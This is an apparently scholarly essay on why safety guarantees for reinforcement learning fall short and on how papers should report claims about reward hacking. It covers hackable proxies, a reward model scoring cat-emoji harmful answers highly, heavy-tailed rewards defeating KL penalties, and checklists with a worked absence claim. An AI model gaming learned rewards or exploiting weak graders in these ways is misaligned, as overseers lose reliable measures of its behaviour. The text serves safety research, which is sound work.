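All these designs would be unnecessary if developers could find a proxy reward that was safe to maximise. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that this is a demanding requirement. They call two reward functions *hackable* if one policy scores higher than another under the first function but lower under the second. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their main theorem: if the set of policies contains an open region, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

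In an open region, training can slightly adjust the probability of every action in every state, in any combination. If two rewards rank policies differently, some of these adjustments will therefore raise one reward and lower the other.

If there are only finitely many policies, however, such as ten that a developer has already audited, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with at least one other reward function that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the condition, missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The theorem shows that such a reward function exists, but not that a developer's proxy is one.

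These results cover only how the proxy and the true reward rank policies, not how much they disagree. A proxy that ranks two policies in the wrong order counts as hackable even if their true rewards differ by only 0.001, though the mistake is probably harmless. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect proxy when training has this much freedom, but it does not rule out limits on how much true reward a policy can lose.

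A learned reward model can be accurate on its training data and still lead to a policy that behaves terribly. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) calls a data distribution safe if every reward model with low average error on it leads to a policy with low *regret*, the shortfall in true reward compared with the best policy. Any distribution that covers every possibility is safe if the permitted error is small enough. But the permitted error depends on the rarest case in the data, and with a realistic number of cases it is too small to achieve.

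For a fixed average error in the reward model, many training data distributions are unsafe. Suppose a chatbot can give a harmful answer in any of 1,000 styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji. At least one style must make up no more than 0.1% of the reward model's training data. The reward model could give answers in that style the highest possible score when they deserve the lowest, and still have an average error of no more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy that maximised the learned reward could then use that style for every harmful answer.

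Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for training with a penalty. Their result is compatible with the KL bound, which limits how much more common the rare style can become. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the ideal policy produces it at most 7.4 times as often as the reference model. With $\beta=0.05$, the factor is about 485 million, which is too large to be a limit in practice.

The analysis considers the worst reward model consistent with the data, and ordinary training might rarely produce one that bad. It shows that low average error cannot guarantee safety, but does not estimate how often RL will go wrong.

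### Limits too high to be useful

A theorem can be correct and still allow any behaviour. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, trained simulated walking robots with a recovery controller that takes over whenever the robot strays too far from an upright posture. They bound the difference between the robot's return with this help, $J_{\text{mix}}$, and its return without it, $J$:

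$$|J-J_{\text{mix}}|\le\frac{2r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,b$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, positive or negative, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $b$ is the share of time the robot would spend outside the safe region without help. For any $b$, the two returns can't differ by more than $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound adds information only if $b$ is below $1-\gamma$, which is 1% when $\gamma=0.99$. If $b$ were 5% at that discount factor, the bound would be five times the largest possible difference.

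Daneshmand and colleagues acknowledge this and read the bound "structurally", as a guide to what affects the gap. They also point out that the bound limits a difference in return, not the number of falls. The recovery controller has no guarantee, and on one robot 8.7% of its interventions ended in a fall.

The constants can be far worse. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, study an idealised agent that normally earns between 0 and 1 per step but believes that a loss of $L$ is possible. Whenever it can't rule out such a loss, it hands control to a trusted mentor. They prove that the agent never causes an event $E$ before a mentor does if

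$$L\ge2^{K(E)+C}$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and $C$ is a constant. The theorem covers every event simple enough to satisfy this condition, so the designers don't have to anticipate each one. But for an event that takes 100 bits to describe, $L$ must be at least $10^{30}$ times $2^C$, and the proof gives no value for $C$. No computer can run the agent exactly, and the guarantee is only as good as the mentors. It supports the general idea that pessimism about new situations can prevent harm, but gives no usable setting for a real system.

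### Premises that turn out to be false

The KL bound requires a known reward range. A test that gives a reward of 0 or 1 has a range of 1 by design, but a learned reward model may occasionally give an enormous score by mistake. Suppose that, under the reference model, the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$ for every $t$ above 1. This distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve.

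One output in a trillion from the reference model then has a reward above a million. A policy that produced only such outputs would have a divergence of 27.6. With $\beta=0.5$, its penalty would be 13.8 and its reward would be at least a million. The penalty would therefore do almost nothing to prevent outputs that the reference model hardly ever produces. If the high rewards are mistakes, the policy would not improve on the true objective.

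A strict cap on the divergence would still keep the event rare. With a cap of 0.02, the policy could produce these outputs only about 0.1% of the time. Rewards above a million average two million under this distribution, so even at that rate they would raise the policy's average reward by about 2,000. Clipping the reward to a fixed range also restores the bound. It limits how much the policy can gain from the reward model's mistakes, though it doesn't correct them. In practice, a language model with a maximum answer length has finitely many possible outputs, so the range of rewards is always finite, but it may be unknown and far too large for the bound to be useful.

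Shields also depend on an accurate model of the environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory of hackable rewards to models that predict what an action will do. On large sets of policies, almost any two such models that disagree will rank some policies in opposite orders. Restricting training to finitely many policies doesn't guarantee that a safe but imperfect model exists, although it does give that guarantee for rewards. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which the disagreement stays below a chosen tolerance. These results don't show that a particular shield will fail, because a shield can include a safety margin for errors in its model. But an optimiser may well push the system towards states where the model is too optimistic.

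The final claim should include any doubt about its premises. If the premises imply a failure rate of at most $B$, and there is a probability $\alpha$ that they are false, the overall probability of failure is at most $B+\alpha$. For example, if a shield has a proven failure bound of zero but there is a 2% chance that its model contains a serious error, the overall bound is 2%, however rigorous the proof is.

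The bound may also leave out the harm that matters. The drone's basic safety rule was to stay below 3 metres, so hitting the floor or a wall would not have violated it. Yun and colleagues later added two side walls, which required a new base set and retrained controllers. With the walls included, all test episodes were safe again.

### What experiments can add

Researchers can use even a loose bound to identify which quantity to control. The SafeExplorer bound is proportional to the time the robot would spend outside the safe region without the recovery controller. Daneshmand and colleagues cannot observe that time during training, because the controller always steps in, so they track how often it intervenes. They also enlarge the safe region gradually. Across three simulated robots, the full method reduced falls during training by factors of about 21 to 255 compared with standard RL. The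 reduction doesn't make the bound tighter, and other parts of the method contributed to it.

The bound may also identify the wrong quantity to reduce, so it needs to be tested in experiments. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, predicted from theory that occupancy would be a better warning sign than action probabilities, and their experiments supported the prediction. If reducing a quantity has no effect on failures in an experiment, the bound is a poor guide even if the theorem is true.

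Experiments can also show that a bound's premises are false. If a policy in the stated class exceeds the limit, the proof, the implementation or the assumptions must contain an error. Yun and colleagues list model predictive shielding among the provably safe methods, but it had violations in 2.2% of vehicle episodes. At least one condition of its guarantee must therefore have failed in that test, which used a discrete-time controller.

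Passing a test cannot prove the bound. The shield's 10,000 drone-task episodes without a violation are consistent with its theorem and make a frequent implementation error unlikely, but they don't rule out a rare one. The test was demanding, since the same policies violated the limit in every episode without the shield.

The most useful experiments are direct attempts to break the premises. For a shield, researchers could train a policy rewarded only for leaving the safe region, and vary the wind, the sensor delay and the drone's weight. For a KL penalty, they could search for outputs with extreme rewards and measure the reference model's failure rate in unfamiliar situations, using a high-confidence test where possible. For MONA, they could check whether information about later outcomes affects the approval score. A long training run also helps, because it gives the optimiser more chances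 to find a weakness the designers overlooked.

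## What existing reporting standards require and how far they are followed

A reader can check a measured hack rate, or a premise behind a proof, only if the paper explains how the researchers arrived at it. Conferences, research groups and governments already have rules about what to disclose. Most are written for machine learning in general or for tests of finished models, so they cover error bars better than training runs and checkpoints.

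### Conference checklists

In 2019 the machine-learning conference Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) began requiring a reproducibility checklist with every submission. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to items such as whether they had clearly defined their error bars. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) report the results in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*. Authors said they had clearly defined their statistics in 87% of submissions, but that error bars did not apply in 36%. Only 9% of submissions were mainly about theory, so theory papers can explain at most a quarter of the "not applicable" answers.

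NeurIPS (2021) then introduced a broader checklist that reused some of the earlier wording. Its one question about statistics was whether papers reported error bars, for example across random seeds. Later versions added more detailed statistical requirements, which Recht (2025) criticises as excessive in *standard error of what now*. But Recht accepts that the 2021 question was reasonable and gives RL on a simulated robot as an example of a highly variable result, so the criticism is weak for RL experiments.

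The 2026 NeurIPS checklist has 16 questions, and the organisers reject papers that omit it. Authors who report error bars should state which source of variation the bars capture, but they can choose the source. In the earlier example of three runs with 1,000 rollouts each, authors could answer "yes" with either 9% ± 1 or 9% ± 24, provided they explained what the interval covered. However, the guidelines warn against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as a hack rate of −15%.

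Another question covers computing resources. Authors should report the compute used for each run and in total, and disclose whether the project used more than the reported experiments did, for example on failed attempts. This can reveal selective reporting. If a paper presents three runs but the project used enough compute for thirty, readers have reason to ask what the remaining compute was used for.

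The 2026 checklist has no question about the number of training runs or the choice of checkpoint, although the guidelines mention "a few runs" as a limitation that authors might discuss. For results that involve several experiments, the 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* from NAACL, a conference on language processing, did include the exact number of training and evaluation runs. It also included the criterion for selecting hyperparameters, which are the settings that researchers fix before training.

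### Guidance written for reinforcement learning

Patterson and colleagues give much more specific advice. They consider five runs too few for a strong claim in almost all cases, and warn that even 30 can be too few if results are heavily skewed. In one of their examples, about 5% of the agents trained with a standard algorithm performed very badly on a small navigation task. With ten runs, there is a 60% chance that none of the agents performs this badly. Researchers would then overestimate average performance and underestimate the variation, and they couldn't detect either error from their data.

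For claims about individual agents, they recommend *tolerance intervals*. A confidence interval for the mean narrows as researchers add runs, but a tolerance interval estimates the range that contains a stated share of all runs, so it never shrinks to zero. A one-sided version suits safety claims. Suppose researchers take the highest hack rate among $R$ runs as a limit that at least 90% of future runs will stay under. If hack rates vary continuously, the probability that this limit is high enough is

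$$1-0.9^R$$

With five runs it is 41%, and it takes 29 runs to reach 95%.

Under the same guidance, researchers should give every agent the same number of steps and, if their claim is about final performance, continue training until the learning curve levels off. They should choose hyperparameters using one set of seeds, then report results from new seeds. If a run fails because its weights diverge, they should investigate it rather than discard or replace it.

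Patterson and colleagues tested the value of this advice by repeating a well-known experiment on soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm for simulated robots. The original paper used five runs. With 30 runs and the published settings, average performance was lower and the gap between the best and worst runs was wider. Some widening was expected, because that gap tends to grow with the number of runs. They then added 10,000 steps of random exploration at the start, which appeared in some of the original code but not in the paper. This brought the average close to the published one. They matched the published results most closely when they kept only the best five of the 30 seeds. Selecting seeds could therefore have produced similar results, though the experiment does not show that the original researchers did this.

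Patterson and colleagues argue that researchers who lack the compute for enough runs should study a question they have the resources to answer, perhaps in a smaller environment. They compare this to a laboratory with only one rat, which should not run a one-rat version of an experiment that needs many. NeurIPS is more lenient and accepts "no" to the question about error bars if the authors explain that the extra runs would take too much compute.

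Requiring a minimum number of runs would favour well-funded laboratories, especially in research on large models. Requiring authors only to state how many runs they did would avoid this, because it demands no extra runs. A small group could still publish a single run as evidence that a new kind of hack exists.

### A standard for model reports

Companies usually publish safety test results for new models in *model reports*, also called system cards. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for these reports. It covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but they expect much of it would also suit other risks. They developed its 28 criteria with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so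 about 23 apply to any one test.

Several of the criteria would be useful for RL experiments. Developers should identify the exact version they tested and state whether it is the version they released. If they tested only an earlier version, they must estimate how its capabilities differ from those of the released version to get full credit. They should also describe the limits on time and tokens during testing, and state what result would have changed their conclusion and whether they wrote this down in advance.

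STREAM also requires a measure of uncertainty and, for full credit, the number of evaluation runs. Evaluation runs are repeated tests of one trained model, so the ten benchmark runs in the standard's sample text could support a claim about a released model but not one about a training method.

McCaslin and colleagues accept that publishing some details could help attackers. A developer can instead show those details to an independent organisation, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that organisation in the report. The standard covers only reporting quality, so a developer could receive full marks for thoroughly describing a poor test.

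### Weaker claims when the evidence is secret

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, accepted "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer on its 2024 checklist, with no requirement to weaken the paper's claims. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose a stricter rule. If no outsider can review the evidence, researchers must limit their claim to what the available evidence supports. They argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible, and call this an *evidential inversion*.

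Their rules would apply to *frontier AI safety claims*. These are published assertions about the safety, controllability or social risks of a highly capable general-purpose model, where the assertions could influence governance, standards or purchasing. A model qualifies if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, the threshold for systemic risk in the EU's AI Act. A paper about a smaller model is also covered if it reports any test of certain dangerous capabilities, such as strategic deception or helping to make biological weapons, even if the test does not find the capability.

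The claim must also be normative. "The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" is a description, but it becomes a safety claim if the paper uses it to argue that the model is safe enough to release. Much research on reward hacking would therefore be exempt. For example, a paper that tests a mitigation on a three-billion-parameter research model would not normally make a safety claim, even if large developers later adopted the mitigation.

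A paper that does qualify would include a *claim inventory* listing, for each safety claim, the evidence needed to check it, the uncertainty, and who can see the evidence. A scope statement would identify the kind of checkpoint tested, the test environment, and any components around the model, such as monitors. If the scope statement were missing or vague, reviewers would treat the claim as limited in scope, even if all the evidence was public.

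The inventory would also assign each claim to one of three tiers:

| Disclosure tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | An ordinary empirical conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong conclusion, with stated qualifications |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the research team | Background only, not a conclusion that a model is safe to release |

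Reviewers could challenge the authors' choice of tier. A paper could include a restricted claim, but it would not be suitable for the conference as an empirical study of frontier safety if its main finding depended on that claim.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the system with an invented paper about a refusal-training method. The paper's claim that the model stays below a danger threshold depends on secret prompts, so a panel reviews it confidentially. Its claim that incidents did not increase over 90 days of use is restricted and serves only as background. Its claim that the training raised refusals on a public test from 71% to 94% is fully public. The 95% interval for that increase is 19.4 to 26.7 points.

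We would expect an interval about that wide from testing each model on 750 independent prompts. The inventory entry doesn't include the number of training runs. If only one model was trained per arm, other researchers could rerun the test, get the same 23-point increase, and still not know whether training new models would produce it again. The example would then meet the highest standard of disclosure even though the claim about the training method was largely untested.

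The proposal would begin with five additional checklist questions. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would confidentially review up to five papers, at an estimated 40 to 60 hours each. Sanctions, from a request for revision to rejection, would follow in the third year. The 2026 NeurIPS checklist has no section of this kind.

Vishwarupe and colleagues respond to the objection that some evidence is too dangerous to share by saying that medical ethics boards and security researchers already review sensitive material in confidence. They acknowledge that there are few qualified reviewers and that some have ties to the companies under review. Panel members would therefore have to withdraw if they had collaborated with the authors under review in the previous five years.

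Another objection is that companies could publish elsewhere. But companies value the credibility of peer review, and readers can infer something about a claim if a company refuses to allow even confidential review. These points only partly answer the objection, because companies already make many of their most important safety claims in their own model reports, which a conference cannot regulate. The proposal does not generally favour rich laboratories, because large companies hold much of the secret evidence and would have to weaken more of their claims.

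### What the standards leave out

The table compares the current NeurIPS checklist with the two proposals and the RL guidance.

| Information | NeurIPS, 2026 | STREAM | Patterson and colleagues | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training runs | Only as a possible limitation | No | Yes, almost always more than five | No |
| Training budget | Compute per run and in total | No | Yes, in steps | Training configuration, for some claims |
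| Uncertainty | Error bars and their source | Interval and number of evaluation runs | Intervals across training runs | Interval for every safety figure |
| Failed or discarded runs | Extra compute used | No | Keep them in the results | No |
| Version of the model tested | No specific question | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | No | No | No | No |
| Positive control | No | No | No | No |

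The last two rows matter most for claims that a failure is absent. Authors could follow all four sets of rules and still report only the safest of twenty checkpoints, or an experiment in which the untreated model never hacked. The advice to choose hyperparameters with one set of seeds and test them with another could easily extend to checkpoints, but researchers would have to extend it themselves.

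### Law and company policy

Legal duties are broader and less specific. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days.

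Companies have also made their own commitments. In its April 2026 policy, Anthropic promises public risk reports with few redactions and private versions for external reviewers, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues. McCaslin and colleagues quote a commitment by OpenAI to publish the scope of its tests and its reasons for releasing a model. None of the duties and commitments they describe specifies a number of training runs or a rule for choosing a checkpoint. These omissions matter more for claims about training methods than for claims about one released model. A poorly supported claim about a training method could influence regulation, because the European AI Office also draws on peer-reviewed research when it develops standards.

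### What papers report in practice

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that applied deep RL to cybersecurity. They chose papers that appeared in highly ranked venues or had many citations. Two reviewers assessed each paper and gave it the benefit of the doubt when the evidence was ambiguous.

| Information in the paper | Adequate | Partial | Absent |
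|---|---|---|---|
| Several training runs and analysis of their variation | 22 | 6 | 38 |
| Evidence that training had levelled off | 19 | 19 | 28 |
| Hyperparameters | 21 | 24 | 21 |

In 58% of these papers, readers could not tell whether the result was typical or came from one lucky run. In 42%, readers had no evidence that the result would stay the same with longer training. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Five is low by Patterson and colleagues' standard, but would still be a large improvement for most of these papers.

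These figures come from one application of RL and may not hold for safety research. Safety studies vary widely in how many runs they use. Heath used a single seed for most configurations, Jose and Stastny had four or five runs per condition, and Tomilin and colleagues normally had ten. These three studies are too few to show what is typical of the field.

Model reports omit different information. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM criteria. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met fully or partly in at least one report, but the best-documented tests met 11 of 20 criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude and 5 of 19 for Gemini. The companies published all three reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison did not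 test compliance. The three researchers had helped write the standard, but they invited the companies to dispute their assessments.

For a test of practical virology knowledge, OpenAI and Anthropic reported human experts' scores but no labelled confidence intervals, while Google DeepMind reported the intervals but not the scores. No report included an example question, fully described how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or gave a concrete result that would have changed the company's conclusion.

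OpenAI's report omitted information that affected how readers would interpret its virology test scores. OpenAI found no difference between o3 and its predecessor o1, which both scored 59% in an easier format with one correct answer per question. When the test's developers later required models to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, but Reed and colleagues argue that readers also needed to know how it might affect the comparison. OpenAI could not have compared the two formats at the time, because the recommended multiple-answer format came out only after its report.

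### Whether checklists change behaviour

Critics often suspect that authors fill in checklists by rote, and the 2019 NeurIPS data offer some support for this. Authors said they had supplied code with about 40% of submissions, but at least one reviewer confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers. For the rest, some authors may have answered incorrectly, and some reviewers may have overlooked the code. Only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful.

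Fewer than half of the accepted papers at NeurIPS 2018 linked to code in their final versions, compared with 74% in 2019, when the conference introduced the checklist and a policy that expected, but did not require, code for papers about new algorithms. The policy is a more direct explanation for the increase than the checklist. Part of the increase may also reflect a wider trend, since 67% of ICML's accepted papers had code in 2019. Pineau and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that the programme had improved the quality of papers.

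The evidence from medicine is stronger. Pineau and colleagues cite a review which found that CONSORT, a checklist for randomised trials, made reports more complete on 22 items. More complete reports make weak trials easier to recognise, though the trials themselves are not necessarily better.

Missing information can also prevent replication. In a study of 255 machine-learning papers, also cited by Pineau and colleagues, the replicator reproduced the results of 85% of the papers whose authors helped, but only 4% of those whose authors did not reply. Authors with reliable results may have been more willing to help, so the gap probably overstates the value of the extra information.

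The wording of a question affects how easily authors can answer it by rote. They can easily answer "yes" to "Did you report error bars?" without thinking, but for NAACL's item on the exact number of training runs they have to give a figure, which reviewers can compare with the results and, if released, the training logs.

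## What a defensible claim should report

Existing rules contain little about how researchers should choose a checkpoint or show that an experiment could have detected the failure it tested for. The eleven items below are proposed to fill that gap. Most of them require a number, because papers already discuss their limitations in general terms. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) checked ten alignment papers and found a substantive discussion of limitations in nine. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This evidence is rough, since one person read only ten papers, but it suggests that another paragraph of caveats would add little.

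### The claim and the runs behind it

A report should first state what kind of claim it makes: existence, prevalence, comparison, absence or guarantee. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the claim being tested first in its reporting checklist, before seeds and training budget. That order makes sense because five runs may be plenty for one claim and far too few for another. Gupta and colleagues also want authors to explain why their number of trials supports the scope of the claim.

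The report should state whether the claim is about a checkpoint or a recipe. "The model trained with our method hacks less" could mean either. Researchers should give the run and training step for a claim about a checkpoint, and the starting model and environment for a claim about a recipe.

The claim should next report how many runs were started, finished and dropped, and why each was dropped. This takes little space. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), a study of language-model pre-training, accounts for all 32 of its runs in one table, which shows that none crashed or resumed after an interruption. *Memory or a Clock?* reports that a planned restart of the computer ended one run and a memory shortage ended another. Both were repeated with the same seeds and the partial output was kept, so readers can judge whether the interruptions could have affected the results.

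Researchers should also publish every run's result. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) does this by plotting a separate line for each seed. An average can mislead even when its caption is accurate. Jose and Stastny plot hack rates during training, averaged over only the runs that learned to hack, and the curves end near 100%. They disclose the selection in the caption, but a reader who missed it might conclude that every run hacked. Readers can calculate whichever average they need from the individual results.

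A claim should report the unit of analysis with the interval, because the margin in the earlier three-run example was 1 point or 24 points depending on the unit.

### How researchers made the measurement

The report should give the training budget and the hack rate at several points during training. It should also mark censored runs, which include both runs that never reach the onset threshold and runs that have already passed it at the first evaluation. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* treats the second kind as upper bounds. If the first evaluation is at step 100 and the model has already passed the threshold, we know only that onset came at or before step 100.

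Comparing methods at only one training budget can hide what happens at another. Verma describes a comparison of methods for stabilising training in which one method had the best validation accuracy at step 40 but never completed the 100 steps, while another had the highest training reward over all 100.

A report should say when the selection rule was chosen as well as what it was, because a rule chosen after seeing the results gives much less protection. *Memory or a Clock?* shows how much a written plan can change a conclusion. An agent with memory had beaten a smaller one without memory by 25 percentage points. Before the follow-up, the author decided that the memory agent would have to win by at least 15 points against a memory-free agent of the same size that was told how many steps had passed. It won by only 3.3 points, so the paper reports the hypothesis as unsupported even though the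 difference was statistically significant. The final test used 64 new maps, which the author opened only once, after finalizing the analysis. The paper labels comparisons added along the way as exploratory.

A safety study could set a similar threshold, such as a reduction of at least 20 percentage points in the share of runs that hack. Without one, researchers could present any detectable improvement as a success.

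The positive control and each arm's task success show whether an absence of hacking is informative. Heath raises the possibility that a learned overseer's approval signal was too weak to teach the agent anything coherent, which would suppress both hacking and useful behaviour. Reporting honest task success for both arms can reveal this.

Readers also need the grader's error rates and the exact rule for counting hacks. In one environment, Deng and colleagues count a rollout as a hack even if the program is correct, provided the model also wrote a test weaker than the real one. Countdown-Code never counts a correct solution as a hack. Both rules are reasonable, but they would produce different hack rates from the same rollouts. The count can also change because of a software bug, such as one listed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* in which code that rescales rewards also rescales the constraint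 costs. Researchers should therefore check that the reported cost is the one the environment returned.

If no failure appeared, the report should give the upper bound on the failure rate from the zero-failure formula and state the number of trials and what counts as one trial.

The last item is any structural bound, with its assumptions and how each was checked. Yun and colleagues prove their shield safe on the assumption that it enforces the safety conditions along the whole predicted path of the backup controller, but the software enforces them only at a finite number of points on that path. They argue that this is enough if the dynamics are smooth and the controller acts quickly. A useful entry would give the spacing of the points and the result of a test with closer spacing. It would also state that the tests ran in a simulator, where the dynamics were known exactly, as they would not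 be for a real drone.

### The minimum for each kind of claim

Requiring all eleven items of every paper would discourage people from reporting new failures. STREAM (McCaslin et al.) distinguishes between meeting the minimum and earning full credit on each criterion. The table below proposes only minimums, which vary with the claim.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Not required |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | One verified case, the rule that makes it a failure, and the number of runs, checkpoints and prompts searched | Repeated runs or a control arm |
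| Prevalence | Failures and total rollouts from a fresh test, the grader's error rates and the selection rule; for a recipe, results from several runs | A second method |
| Comparison | At least four runs per arm, every run's result, a baseline that fails, equal budgets, and task success in both arms | Evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Absence | Everything a comparison needs, an upper bound, the hack-rate curve to the last step, and evidence that the grader catches the failure | A proof |
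| Guarantee | A proof, the class of policies it covers, and a check on each assumption | A minimum number of runs |

A two-sided exact test needs at least four runs per arm to reach the 0.05 level, and most comparisons need more. A claim that a behavior is absent from one checkpoint doesn't need repeated training runs, but it still needs a comparable model that fails the same safety test.

Navaie argues that the evidence should become stricter as the possible failure becomes more severe and harder to reverse. This seems right, so readers cannot tell from the table alone how low an upper bound must be. A bound of 26% might be acceptable in a paper about a puzzle environment, but a company training an agent to manage a power grid would need a much lower one. Navaie cites aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but only as an analogy, because AI researchers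 lack the accident data and well-defined failure modes that make such a number meaningful.

### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a paper claims that "our method eliminates reward hacking". Its report, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Absence, supported by a comparison |
| Checkpoint or recipe | Recipe: one 3-billion-parameter model in one coding environment |
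| Runs | 21 started, 20 finished; one baseline run lost to a power failure and replaced |
| Hack rate of each run | Baseline: 0, 0, 12, 19, 27, 33, 38, 41, 46 and 52%. Treated: 0% in all ten |
| Unit and interval | The run; an exact test on the number of runs that hack |
| Budget and curve | 2,000 steps, with the hack rate measured every 100 steps |
| Selection rule | The checkpoint at step 2,000 in every run, fixed before training |
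| Positive control and competence | 8 of 10 baseline runs hack; both arms solve 40% of tasks honestly |
| Grader and counting rule | Hidden tests, which caught 48 of 50 known hacks; a run counts as hacking if it hacks at least 5% of 500 new tasks |
| Upper bound | 26% of treated runs |
| Structural bound | None |

This is a good experiment, because the baseline hacks and the treated models are just as good at the task.

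For the exact permutation test, there are $\binom{20}{8}=125{,}970$ ways to choose which eight of the 20 runs hack, and in $\binom{10}{8}=45$ of them all eight are baseline runs. Including the equally extreme result in the other direction gives

$$p=\frac{2\times45}{125{,}970}\approx0.0007$$

Chance is therefore a poor explanation. The size of the effect is less certain. The 95% interval for the reduction in the share of hacking runs is 38 to 94 percentage points, using Newcombe's method, a standard way to compare two proportions.

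"Eliminates" is still too strong. By the zero-failure formula, ten clean runs leave an upper bound of $1-0.05^{1/10}$, or 26%, on the share of treated runs that learn to hack. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 clean runs. The 500 clean rollouts from each model give a bound of 0.6%, but only on that model's own hack rate.

One sentence that the evidence supports is:

> We tested our method on one 3-billion-parameter model in one coding environment. None of the ten runs trained with our method for 2,000 steps learned to hack, compared with eight of ten baseline runs (p = 0.0007). Honest task success was equal in both groups. Up to 26% of runs trained with our method in this setting might still learn to hack.

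An abstract could shorten this to "our method greatly reduces the share of runs that learn to hack within 2,000 steps". Vishwarupe and colleagues use *right-scaling* to mean narrowing a claim when outsiders cannot examine the evidence. The same principle works when the evidence is public but limited.

Rewriting a claim can also make it stronger. When Verma checked earlier findings against the number of runs behind them, one was better supported than its original wording suggested. Another, a single-run claim that storing a model's weights at lower precision did not reduce quality, had to be withdrawn. Verma recommends marking retractions openly instead of quietly editing the old number, so that readers can see which claims passed the check.

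### What could happen after step 2,000

The rewritten claim doesn't distinguish prevention from delay. Suppose that, in every clean run, the chance of starting to hack is the same at each step. In the baseline arm, 20% of runs are still clean at step 2,000. If the method only makes hacking start $k$ times later, a treated run at step 2,000 has had as much opportunity to hack as a baseline run at step $2{,}000/k$. The probability that all ten treated runs are clean is then

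$$\left(0.2^{1/k}\right)^{10}=0.2^{10/k}$$

A method that doubles the time before hacking begins would produce these clean results about 0.03% of the time, so the experiment practically rules out so short a delay. A fivefold delay would produce them 4% of the time, and a tenfold delay 20% of the time. Even with a tenfold delay, 80% of runs would be hacking by step 20,000.

The chance that real hacking will start is rarely constant. In the coding run by Beigi and colleagues, the model's understanding changed measurably about 40 steps before sustained hacking. If a similar change is under way in the treated runs, the delay could be shorter than this calculation suggests. The claim also doesn't cover other models or environments, or hacks that the hidden tests cannot detect.

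### Dividing a compute budget

Researchers can spend compute on more runs, longer runs or more test rollouts. The error formula gives the best number of rollouts once they have chosen a length. Let $F$ be the compute needed to train one run, $e$ the compute for one test rollout, and $C$ the total. The number of runs is $R=C/(F+en)$. Writing $\sigma_b$ for the standard deviation between runs, including variation between checkpoints, and $\sigma_w$ for that between rollouts, the variance of the average is

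$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar h)=\frac{1}{C}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}\right)(F+en)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $n$ to zero gives the best number of rollouts per run:

$$n^*=\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_b}\sqrt{\frac{F}{e}}$$

Suppose each of the 2,000 training steps uses 256 rollouts, and a training rollout takes twice as much compute as a test rollout because it also contributes to an update. Then $F/e$ is about a million. With a hack rate near 10%, $\sigma_w$ is 0.3, and if runs differ by 8 points, $\sigma_b$ is 0.08. The best number of test rollouts is about 3,750 per run, which use less than half a percent of the compute. Using 500 would raise the variance by only 2%.

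If each test is a long conversation with an automated auditor that takes a thousand times as much compute, the best number of tests falls to about 120, and testing takes about a tenth of the budget.

Extra testing helps more when each run gets a yes-or-no verdict than when it gets a success rate. In *Memory or a Clock?*, detecting a 5-point difference in final success would take 43 pairs of runs if each run is evaluated once, or 36 if each is evaluated three times. The study also used two consecutive tests of 32 maps each to decide whether a run had "acquired" the task. Replaying the saved checkpoints changed this verdict for 8 of 30 runs. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that acquired the task would take 93 pairs with one evaluation per run, but 46 with three. A study that counts hacking runs therefore needs enough rollouts to classify runs near its threshold, although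 no run in the hypothetical case above is close to 5%.

More runs also can't make up for a small set of test tasks. With 64 test maps, *Memory or a Clock?* would need 21 pairs of runs to estimate the gap on those maps to within 5 points, but 178 to estimate it as precisely for new maps. Adding maps would take much less compute than training another 157 pairs.

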